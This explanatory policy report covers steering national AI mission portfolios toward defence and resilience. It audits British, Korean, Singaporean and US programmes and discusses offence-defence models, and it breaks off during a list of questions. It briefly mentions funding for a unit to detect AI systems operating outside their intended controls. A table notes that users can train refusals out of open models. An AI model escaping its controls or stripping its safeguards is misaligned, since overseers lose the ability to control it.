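# Steering national AI missions toward defence and resilience

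## What it means to steer national AI missions toward defence

Many governments now organise their spending on artificial intelligence (AI) into missions, which are publicly funded programmes with a stated goal and usually a deadline and a responsible lead. One mission might aim to shorten hospital waiting lists, another to improve flood forecasts, and another to find and repair flaws in the software that runs the power grid. A minister with a fixed AI budget has to choose which missions to fund and how much each one gets. Steering missions toward defence means giving weight in that choice to how much each mission would help if AI also made it easier to design a pathogen or break into a network.

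The best-known mission is the Apollo programme, which set out to land Americans on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. A mission portfolio is the full set of missions a government funds, with the money and computing power given to each. A government that puts 70% of its AI budget into drug discovery, 20% into weather forecasting and 10% into network security has a portfolio of three missions, and the percentages are a better guide to its priorities than the missions' titles.

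A middle power is a country that has real research and industrial capacity but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Britain and France are examples. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, defines the term more broadly to include any country that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aims to influence how AI develops.

Resilience is the ability of a society or system to withstand a shock and recover from it. A hospital is resilient if staff can keep treating patients while the computer network is down, and can then restore the network. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) adds that a society becomes more resilient as it learns, over repeated cycles, to adapt better to what AI systems can do.

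### Putting protection first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of threats to human survival. He argued that bans are weak because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the natural environment.

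Governments can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, at least when no particular country gains from them. Much general AI spending would probably count as neutral.

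Suppose a new way of attacking hospital networks becomes widely available in 2030, and a working defence would reach hospitals in 2034 without a special effort. Hospitals would be exposed for four years. A mission that delivers the defence in 2031 would cut this to one year. The "lead time gained" is how much earlier a defence arrives than it would have without the mission, which in this case is three years. Delaying the attack until 2033 instead would also cut the exposure to one year.

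A minister cannot judge a defensive mission by its invention date alone, because low uptake and offensive spillover can reduce or even reverse the gain. Uptake is the share of the intended defenders who actually use the mission's result, and offensive spillover is the help that the result gives to attackers. In a made-up example, 40% of hospitals install the defence in 2031 and the rest in 2034, while the mission's published findings let attackers finish their work a year early, in 2029. The early adopters face two years of exposure and the others face five. The average is 3.8 years, compared with four years without the mission. If uptake were below a third, the mission would make hospitals less safe on average.

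### Which technologies to hurry, and when that is possible

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned a suggestion Bostrom had made twenty years earlier into advice for research funders, regulators and philanthropists. It used clean energy as its model, because the early arrival of one set of technologies there reduces the damage from another. The paper distinguishes technologies that increase a risk, technologies that reduce it, and lower-risk substitutes. The risk-reducing group includes safety and defensive technologies. Most of the examples below come from a chapter that draws on the paper, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, by Sandberg, one of the paper's five co-authors.

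| Kind of technology | What it does to the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or enlarges one | Research that makes a pathogen spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology so that it does less harm | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Leaves the dangerous technology as it is and limits the damage | Seat belts and crumple zones in cars |
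| Substitute | Delivers the same benefit with less danger | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

Anyone using the scheme must be able to predict a technology's effects and change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues find only that both are "sometimes viable".

According to Sandberg, a technology's dangers are easiest to foresee when they come from one of its defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more powerful than any conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But in the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.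 Foresight is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and indirect. AI is one of these, so officials are more likely to judge correctly the application a mission will produce than the model inside it.

Funding speeds up a technology most when its field has had little attention or when a technical core already exists and needs improving. Sandberg relies on the example of solar power. The price of a solar module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings bring the price down to about 11% of its starting level (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so whoever pays the high early prices makes cheap modules available sooner for everyone. He is warier of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more, but in an arms race and with a noticeable share of a superpower's budget,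 which is more than any middle power can spend.

In the October 2022 version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, and thought it could help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Their revised abstract of December 2023 is more modest, offering "one lens" for generating options, which governments should then examine more broadly. The later wording is the better guide for a budget, because the scheme can help a minister identify candidate missions but can't show how a vaccine mission compares with a cheaper mission on flood warnings.

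### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, reached a similar position out of enthusiasm for technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead progress in the right direction. He pointed to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments acted together through the Montreal Protocol, and to solar panels, which improved because decades of concern about the climate drew in engineers, companies and public money.

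Yet arguments for slowing technology down made him "very uneasy", since delay is harmful and industries depend on one another. So he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people against physical attack, disease, hacking and manipulation. It aims to shift the offence-defence balance, which is how easily attackers can cause harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it.

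Defensive acceleration is one half of differential technology development. Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others, and Buterin's first essay concentrated on speeding up. A government can do this without a treaty or a fight with an industry. Sandberg also expects speeding up to win support more easily than slowing down, because researchers welcome new funds and resist cuts to their field.

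The contrast has since become less sharp. Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, the defences will come too late unless somebody also slows the dangerous work. In *d/acc* (2025) he conceded that his first essay had offered no specific strategy for slowing it. He now supported legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would favour a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He regarded both as stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, likewise treats slowing down as a way to allow time for countermeasures such as vaccines and safety research. A pause is therefore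 more useful to a country that has defences in development.

Part of Buterin's programme fits poorly with a government mission. He wants defences that do not give central authorities more power, and he worries that central planners fit their plans to present conditions and lose touch as those conditions change. A minister who picks five goals and a lead for each is doing central planning. Buterin prefers open-source work with decentralised funding. A government can partly accommodate him by publishing what its missions produce, but publication is also the main way spillover reaches attackers.

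*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a harder objection. It doubts that defensive acceleration could keep the world safe under light regulation, because defences would have to work in every relevant domain and against every weapon of mass destruction, which it does not expect. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone but a much weaker one to funding a particular mission, and the paper accepts that the approach may avoid some risks.

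### Countries that do not control the frontier

Speeding up protective technology matters most to countries that have little say over slowing dangerous technology. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers. Chatham House concludes that no middle power can feasibly compete with the scale and spending of those two countries, and that middle powers face severe constraints on nearly every input, from talent and data to chips, though it thinks some control and leverage are within reach. A Canadian or South Korean law can govern how people in that country use a model, but it will not stop a laboratory in California from training the next one. Bostrom saw the same difficulty with national bans in general, because a less scrupulous country can go ahead even if most countries pass and enforce them.

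The more actors decide independently whether to fund a protective technology, the more likely it is that at least one will. Sandberg builds here on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that one mistaken actor is enough to release something harmful. If each of ten countries has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. The same reasoning favours beneficial technologies, because one willing funder is enough. If five governments each have a 70% chance of wrongly turning down a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one funds it is about 83%. A middle power can be that funder without agreement from the United States or China.

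Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used both to protect and to harm. A government that mistakes a harmful project for a protective one also needs nobody's permission to pursue it, a risk that Sandberg's optimism rather hides. Middle powers still depend partly on the leaders, because a country whose mission needs a frontier model may have to negotiate trusted access. This arrangement gives vetted defenders a capable model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than the public.

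### Resilience as the neglected defence

Middle powers have a further reason to look at defence if capable models will spread whatever anyone does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this spread in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The essay, which launches a research organisation, charts views of AI by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects.

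Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously, so they argue for a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is only one part. They write that resilience is "the most neglected component today" and must become central. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take the technology seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, which leads the critics to put most of their effort into slowing the models. Defenders of the status quo see the bottlenecks well but treat existing institutions as fixed.

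The claim that defence is neglected is one of their four founding theses, so it is a judgement about priorities, not a measurement. Interest is growing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But this interest does not itself protect anyone, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. The thesis looks plausible if neglect is measured against need. Officials can check line by line whether it holds for a given country's budget.

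Bottlenecks also affect what a defensive mission should deliver. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in the models. If they are right, a mission that ends with a prototype stops before the slow part. In *d/acc*, Buterin illustrates success with a fictional city that easily contains an outbreak of a new virus in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and about 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Together, these measures bring transmission below one new case per infection. They depend almost entirely on installing equipment and changing habits, and governments can fund both.

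### Three questions that decide the matter

To steer AI missions toward defence, officials need to tell defensive applications from offensive ones before funding them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that these labels are as obvious as they sound. A seemingly defensive missile shield, for example, may make a country feel freer to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to accelerate included surveillance and superintelligence, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now include superintelligence. If the labels are unreliable, a defensive portfolio could speed up the dangers it was meant to prevent.

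On whether missions redirect research, Sandberg thinks academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily". That could mean that scientists take up new problems when funding shifts, or that they describe their old problems in new words. Only the first would help develop a defence sooner.

One country's redirection can matter globally, because a single willing government can be enough to get a pathogen sensor built. For the same reason, another government might have built it anyway. If that would have happened a year later, the first government gained one year of lead time, however much it spent.

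## Auditing what national AI missions pay for now

An adviser who wants to move a portfolio toward defence first has to find out what it funds, and headlines are a poor guide. The title of Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described a whole British package as security funding, although about a third of the itemised money was for other things, such as a chip-design academy and investment in start-ups.

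An audit has four steps:

1. List every mission, including any without "AI" in the name, and note the date of the list.
2. Beside each mission, record its money, the years the money covers, and its computing power. Gifts from companies go in a separate column.
3. Sort each mission by its main purpose: growth, science, defence against threats, or military.
4. Divide each group's money by the total for the same years, and do the same for computing power.

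Sorting takes the most judgement. A workable rule is to ask what result would let the minister declare success. If the answer is more exports or cheaper services, the mission belongs under growth, even if it also makes people safer. A better battery that also catches fire less often is still a growth project, but the audit should note the safety benefit. Two people should sort the list separately, and where they disagree, the audit should report the share under each classification.

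In this audit, "defence" means protection against pathogens, disasters, network attacks and accidents. Budget documents often use the word for the armed forces, so a keyword search will mix the two meanings.

### Why the count and the money disagree

Four of the ten itemised lines in the British package of October 2026 were for security. They made up 67% of the money because they were larger on average than the other lines. Counting lines would put security at only 40% of the package, because it gives a £15m prize the same weight as a £165m biosecurity initiative.

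A count also depends on how officials divide up their work. The biosecurity initiative has two parts, a £100m laboratory and £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures. If the Treasury had listed them separately, five of the eleven lines (45%) would have been for security, with no change in spending.

Spending is usually a better measure than the number of missions, but it measures effort rather than protection. A fusion reactor costs far more than a tool that repairs software, yet the tool may protect more people. Counting missions is still useful because governments often publish a list of missions before they publish budgets, and the list shows which goals officials thought deserved a national programme.

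### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's science ministry announced K-Moonshot in February 2026. The national programme aims to double research productivity with AI by 2030 and complete 12 missions by 2035. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Launches Its Own 'Genesis Mission'*, the missions are new drugs, brain-machine interfaces, nuclear power, nuclear fusion, solar cells, humanoid robots, physical AI (AI that operates machines), space, materials, AI scientists, semiconductors and quantum technology.

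None of the 12 is chiefly about defence or resilience. Ten aim mainly at products, energy or industrial strength, and the other two, AI scientists and quantum technology, are closer to science. On a generous reading, several have protective uses. For example, drug research might yield an antiviral, and solar cells could keep a clinic open when the grid fails. These would be side benefits, though a mission's director could choose to pursue them.

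The ministry expected K-Moonshot projects to total about 500 billion won in 2027. That figure is uncertain because it includes projects under feasibility study, projects still in planning and newly planned ones. The ministry also intended to secure about 8,000 of the government's advanced graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and to allocate them "strategically". An auditor would want to know how many each mission gets, because a mission with little cash but 2,000 processors may be larger than it looks from its budget.

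The list has changed little since February. Ministers confirmed the missions in March, and Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony* reports that 12 directors took up their posts in May. They have authority over everything from choosing tasks to bringing the technology to market. The nuclear power mission now has a narrower label, "SMR ships", which apparently means ships powered by small modular reactors.

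A much smaller Korean programme does include disaster work. In June 2026 the ministry launched six projects to build specialised AI models, with 22.5 billion won in total for 2026 to 2029. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Power Bio, Nuclear Fusion, and Secondary Batteries*, five cover drug responses, new materials, fusion, reactor safety assessments and batteries. In the sixth, a team at Pohang University of Science and Technology will combine climate and disaster data to improve analysis of heatwaves, floods and earthquakes.

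The disaster model is one of six projects sharing 22.5 billion won over four years. That is about 5.6 billion won a year, or roughly 1% of what the ministry expects for K-Moonshot in 2027. If the six projects share the money equally, the disaster model gets about 0.9 billion won a year, or 0.2% of the two programmes' combined funding. Moving 1% of K-Moonshot's expected 2027 money to the disaster model would raise its yearly funding more than sixfold.

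South Korea's science ministry did not include protection among the goals that would each get a national director. However, the country's weather service, health agencies and emergency planners may pay for forecasting and early warning from budgets that aren't labelled as AI missions. An auditor has to check those budgets before concluding from these figures that South Korea neglects disasters.

Singapore built the preference for growth into its selection rule. The government set up a National AI Council to commission missions in sectors with "strong industry relevance and growth potential", and chose advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare (Singapore Budget, *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*, 2026). A mission on flood warnings would be hard to justify under that rule, even if it protected many people.

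None of Singapore's four missions counts as defence. That is provisional, because the government planned to work out the exact problems with industry. A healthcare mission could include outbreak detection, and a connectivity mission could include network security.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) kept the same four sectors in May. The ministry cited more than S$1 billion for public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030 but gave no separate budget for the missions, so an auditor cannot calculate shares of spending. The ministry also promised to build up AI testing, assurance and safety, but under a different heading, so an audit confined to the missions would miss that work.

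### The Genesis Mission

The U.S. Genesis Mission is a natural comparison, although the United States is not a middle power, because the Korean ministry presented K-Moonshot as a Korean version of it. The programme brings federal laboratories and technology companies together to apply AI to 26 challenges. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives enough information to sort the challenges by describing the aim and expected national benefit of each.

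| Main purpose | Challenges | Share of the 26 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and industry | 13 | 50% | Fusion power, critical minerals, data centres |
| Science | 5 | 19% | Particle accelerators, quantum algorithms |
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 19% | Linking weapons design with production |
| Defence against threats | 3 | 12% | Responding to nuclear emergencies |

The three defensive challenges all concern nuclear or radiological material. One would help emergency teams assess an incident within hours instead of days. Another would search satellite images and other data for signs that somebody is diverting nuclear material, and the third would trace such material to its source. None of the 26 challenges is mainly about pandemics or network attacks, though the department expects its biotechnology challenge to help biosecurity and its power-grid challenge to improve resilience.

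Some of these placements are debatable. The tracing work is meant to deter attackers by making American retaliation credible, so an auditor could reasonably call it military. That would leave two defensive challenges, or 8% of the list. Another auditor might count the tracing work as defensive and add the challenges on the power grid, water forecasting and the clean-up of radioactive waste, for a total of six, or 23%. The list doesn't include budgets, so defence's share of the money could be quite different.

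The choice of department explains part of the pattern. The Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons and runs large physics laboratories, so its challenges lean toward both. A government that asks only one ministry for missions will tend to get missions that reflect that ministry's existing work.

### The British package

Britain's package looks very different. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, listed four items under AI security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added those four to the other itemised lines to get £621m, a total the government had not presented.

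| Line | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Defence against threats |
| AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | £120m | Defence against threats |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Defence against threats |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Defence against threats |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60m | Growth |
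| Research and procurement scheme | £60m | Growth |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Growth |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Science |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Growth |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | Unclear |

The four security items come to £415m, or two thirds of the itemised money. That itemised total omits a further £10m a year for studying AI's effects on jobs and industry, which Stan (2026) lists in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Three years of that funding would add £30m and lower the security share to 64%.

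A bigger gap is the missing spending periods. Only the £23m for the AI Economics Institute has a stated period, of three years. The £415m would be a large effort if the government spent it in one year, but over four years it would be about £104m a year.

It is also hard to tell how much of the money is new. The Treasury called the £120m for the AI Security Institute and the £60m for the Sovereign AI Fund "additional", and together these make up 29% of the itemised total. It called the biosecurity initiative and the vulnerability centre "new", but a department can fund a new institution from its existing budget.

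The extra £60m for the fund comes on top of £500m. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, dates the fund's launch to April 2026, but the government's 2025 Spending Review had already promised up to £500m for a Sovereign AI Unit. An auditor who adds up press releases could easily count the £500m twice. The procurement scheme needs the same care because the government had already launched a competition under it in August (*100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). October's £60m may pay for part of that competition or come on top of it.

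OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200m in computing, model credits and technical support. This could be worth twice the lab's public funding, so an audit should record it. But adding it to the government's money would raise the security share to 75% without the Treasury spending anything more.

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the package grew within days, to more than £700m in the Budget of 28 October. The additions included £40m for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24m for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. These two items bring the itemised total to £685m, of which £479m (70%) is for security. At least £15m of the announced total is not itemised here.

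### The rest of British AI spending

Even when two thirds of a package goes to defence, most of the portfolio it belongs to may go to other things. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 review gave £2bn to the government's AI action plan, including £240m for the AI Security Institute and the money promised to the Sovereign AI Unit. This appears to be the same sum that WiredGov describes as funding for computing capacity and the new unit from 2026 to 2030.

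UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, committed £1.6bn to AI over four years, according to a release that UKPOL reproduces. The government has also published a £1.1bn plan for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over the technology. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750m of this is for a supercomputer and domestic chips.

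Together with the £621m announced on 24 October, these programmes come to about £5.3bn. Of that, £655m (12%) is clearly for defence, made up of the £415m and the Security Institute's earlier £240m.

The true share could be higher. UKRI's £1.6bn includes work it does for a government department, so some of that money may also be counted in the £2bn. If the UKRI money and the sovereignty plan were both entirely within the £2bn, which is very unlikely, the total would fall to £2.6bn and the defence share would rise to 25%. UKRI probably also funds some protective research that these headline figures do not show separately. The £500m R&D Missions Accelerator Programme, which WiredGov also describes, covers security and climate alongside health and productivity, and could include more such research. Even so, the share seems very unlikely to approach the two thirds in the October package.

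The defence share depends more on whether sovereignty spending counts as resilience than on any of these details. A consultant quoted by SC Media UK says the plan aims to remove single points of dependency and failure, and British MPs have warned that allies may not always provide access to critical technology. A domestic supercomputer would help if a foreign supplier cut Britain off, but it would not by itself detect a pathogen or repair a hospital's network. Counting the whole £1.1bn as defence would raise the share from 12% to 33%. It would be better to record the money under growth, note its contribution to resilience, and reclassify money as defence only when a defensive mission receives time on the machine.

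Budgets and programme names also change after the announcement. UKRI warns in *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* that its figures "should be treated as a guide" and may not match what it finally spends. A department's budget memorandum to the UK Parliament records about £40.5m for "AI Exemplars (now known as AI Frontiers)". Ministers had announced £42m, but the department received less after an adjustment under the Barnett formula, which the Treasury uses to share funding among the nations of the United Kingdom. Somebody searching only for the original name and amount could conclude that the programme had been dropped.

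### What pulls portfolios toward growth

Governments usually adopt AI strategies to promote economic growth. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* presented AI as almost indispensable to achieving the highest sustained growth in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In March 2026, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* set out the then Chancellor Rachel Reeves's aim for the fastest AI adoption in the G7. Her successor, John Healey, made security much more prominent, but the Treasury still justified it partly by its economic value, arguing that Britain will realise AI's opportunities only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand attack.

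Growth also comes with figures that ministers can easily quote in speeches. Koopman reports a Treasury claim, based on OECD estimates, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, productivity would be about 4% to 14% higher than it would otherwise be.

The benefit of a defensive mission is harder to show. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost £200bn, and a mission reduces that chance by a tenth. The mission is worth £200m a year on average, but in most years there would have been no attack anyway, so no one can point to one that it prevented. Some of the benefit may also go to other countries, whose citizens do not vote for the minister.

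Companies also pull missions toward products they can sell. LG Electronics and Hyundai Engineering & Construction attended the launch of K-Moonshot, along with smaller firms, universities and research institutes. Manufacturers of robots and reactors can help design a mission and later sell its results, but no comparable organisation represents the people a future flood would harm.

Fear of falling behind has the same effect. The Korean ministry presented K-Moonshot as a response to the widening lead of the United States and China, and a government that sees AI as a race will naturally choose missions that let it measure its position against its rivals.

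Growth is still a reasonable goal, since a richer country can afford better hospitals and stronger flood barriers, and most of an AI budget may well belong in missions that promote it. But if missions must promise growth to be considered, as in Singapore, officials will reject many defensive missions before comparing their benefits with anything else. Reserving part of the budget for missions that officials judge by the harm avoided would solve that problem, though they would still have to decide how large the reserve should be.

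### Why military budgets belong in the audit

Military AI is growing quickly. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) cites estimates that military-technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7bn in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private investment in the military sector as a whole exceeded $48bn in 2025. These sums are private and did not all go to AI, so they cannot replace a government's own figures. But Bego attributes investors' interest largely to the promise of high government spending and to AI's usefulness in war.

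An audit that leaves out military programmes can badly misstate the share of public AI spending that goes to defence against threats. Suppose a government spends £100m on civilian AI missions, of which £20m, or 20%, is defensive in this sense. If the armed forces spend another £300m on AI weapons and logistics, the defensive share of all public AI spending is only 5%. If £30m of that military money protects networks that civilians also use, the share rises to 12.5%. An audit should give both the civilian and combined figures, because a minister for science may control only the civilian spending.

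The two kinds of spending also compete for the same engineers and chips, and often buy the same products. Bego points out that commercial cloud services support military systems, and that armed forces adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis and targeting. Oil and gas companies could, in turn, use military targeting systems to monitor remote installations. The same software might therefore appear in either budget, depending on which ministry signed the contract.

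Silicon Valley grew out of military contracts, and Bego thinks high military spending could now help AI industries mature in smaller countries. She names South Korea and Britain among the places with increasingly vibrant dual-use sectors, but acknowledges that the paper's conclusions are speculative. If she is right, South Korea's military spending could shape its AI industry alongside K-Moonshot, and an audit of the 12 missions would not show that influence.

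Secrecy will leave some gaps. Where a government publishes only a total for military AI, the auditor can calculate the defensive share twice, once assuming that none of that money protects civilians and once assuming that the largest plausible amount does. The auditor also needs to check departments other than the defence ministry. The five nuclear-weapons challenges in the Genesis Mission, for example, belong to the Department of Energy and are on the same list as fusion power and cheaper buildings.

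## Testing whether an application favours defenders

An audit sorts missions by purpose, but a mission meant to protect people can still help attackers more than defenders. One example is DEEP VZN, a $125m programme of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) that most auditors would have classed as biosecurity. According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, it would have prepared workforces in 12 pilot countries over five years to find animal viruses that might harm people.

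BMJ Group (2023) reported concerns that USAID's virus-hunting programme could accidentally start the kind of pandemic it aimed to prevent. Some biologists also warned that publishing the genomes of dangerous viruses would give a blueprint to anyone with the skill to build a virus from its genome. Two officials privately advised USAID's head to shut the programme down, according to The Star's *Virus-hunting programme shut down due to pandemic fear* (2023), and USAID cancelled it before field work began. The critics may have overestimated the danger, but calling the programme "biosecurity" could not show whether they had.

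The label "cyber" does not show whether an application favours defenders, because a program that finds the flaws in a hospital's network can help attackers as well as the hospital. Officials have to examine what a mission will produce, and they have to do it early, since nobody can recall a method or a model once it is public.

### What the offence-defence balance measures

The theory comes from the study of war. In a foundational article on the balance between offence and defence, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether striking first gives an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) build on his article in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, keeping the question about cost and treating the advantage of striking first as a separate matter.

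Jervis also asked whether other countries can tell a state's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Sometimes they can, since a line of forts cannot occupy a neighbour's land and heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify. They look defensive because they can be used only once an enemy plane comes within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

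Countries are safest when defence is cheaper than attack and the two are easy to tell apart. The danger is greatest when attack is cheaper and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, because a country arming to protect itself then resembles one preparing to invade. Flood barriers do not alarm neighbouring countries, but a national programme that breaks into networks to test them might well do so.

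Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that there is no single balance between offence and defence for a whole field. The balance depends on the attacker, the defender and what the attacker wants. It may be easy for a criminal gang to extort money from a small clinic but hard for a foreign intelligence service to get into a central bank. A mission proposal for "better cyber defence" cannot be tested if it names neither the attacker nor the defender.

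*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* goes further and argues that technologies have no necessary balance of their own. Like Nielsen, it uses missile defence as an example, and it concludes that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. This is a good reason not to call a technology defensive in all circumstances. But the argument is mainly about rivalry between states, and statecraft will not stop floods or extortion gangs. The essay also accepts that AI and biotechnology are partial exceptions, and that some defensive acceleration is very promising.

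### How the balance changes as both sides invest

A new AI tool often lets both attackers and defenders do more of what they already do, and the effects may not cancel out. For example, a wall along half a border is of little use because an invading army can go round it. Doubling its length to close the gap makes it far more than twice as useful.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Imagine a program with 10 flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defenders find D, the defenders miss a share of (10 − D)/10, so the expected number of zero days is:

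A × (10 − D)/10

When each side finds two flaws, the attacker has 1.6 zero days on average. When each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds ten, because the defenders have then found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

The formula can also show what happens if attackers copy the result of a defensive mission. In the table below, a mission doubles the number of flaws that defenders find, and a leak then doubles the number that attackers find.

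| Flaws each side finds at the start | Zero days without the mission | Zero days if only defenders improve | Zero days if attackers copy the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 of 10 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

After a leak, the public is better off than if the mission had never existed only if each side started by finding more than a third of all flaws. The mission is therefore worthwhile despite a leak if each side starts with four flaws, but not if each starts with two.

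Officials can roughly estimate how many flaws a program contains by hiring two teams to search it separately. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws and four appear on both lists. Each team has found a fifth of the other's flaws, so it has probably found about a fifth of all of them, which puts the total near 100. The true share may be lower, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. If attackers search about as well as these teams, a leaked tool would probably help them more than it helps defenders.

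The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws, whereas real defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. It also counts a flaw as harmless once defenders discover it, although they still have to install a patch. On the other hand, AI tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this overlap favours defenders.

They name four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

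- A point that the defenders cover fully is safe.
- With enough investment, the defenders can cover every point.
- Before then, the attacker can find a gap.
- One gap is enough to do real damage, and the attack fails if there are none.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose each interceptor hits its target half the time and a ship fires two at every incoming missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which means 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. The ship can't stop them all by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Growth on both sides therefore favours the attacker at every level of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so an adviser should not assume that enough investment on both sides will eventually favour defenders in biology.

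### What else tilts an AI application

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that most AI systems are neither offensive nor defensive in themselves. But they think attackers often have the easier job, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole society. They list six factors that shape how people use a system.

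| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Raw capability | How many fields the system works in, and how well it performs in each |
| Accessibility and control | Who may use it, at what cost, and in how much detail they can direct it |
| Adaptability | How easily somebody can modify it or transfer its knowledge to another model |
| Proliferation and release | How the developer distributes it, and how easily it fits into other products |
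| Safeguards | Filters and refusals inside the system, and monitoring of its use |
| Social and political context | International tension, and the strength of regulation |

The factors affect one another. For example, a model that anyone can modify is hard to safeguard because a user can train the refusals out of it. Corsi and colleagues identify access as a bottleneck because tight control can limit even a very capable system, though it limits defenders as well as attackers. Mission designers can usually decide who gets access, so access is a practical place to start.

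The list helps officials check that they have not forgotten anything, but it does not rank or weight the factors, and Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to future research. So two officials could work through all six factors and still disagree about whether to fund a mission.

### Four questions to ask in order

Before asking anything, officials should describe the output in one sentence. "AI for biosecurity" is too vague. "A model, run by the national forensic laboratory, that estimates where an engineered virus came from" is specific enough to test. They can then ask:

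1. Who can use the output?
2. Does an attacker gain from the same result?
3. How fast can each side act on it?
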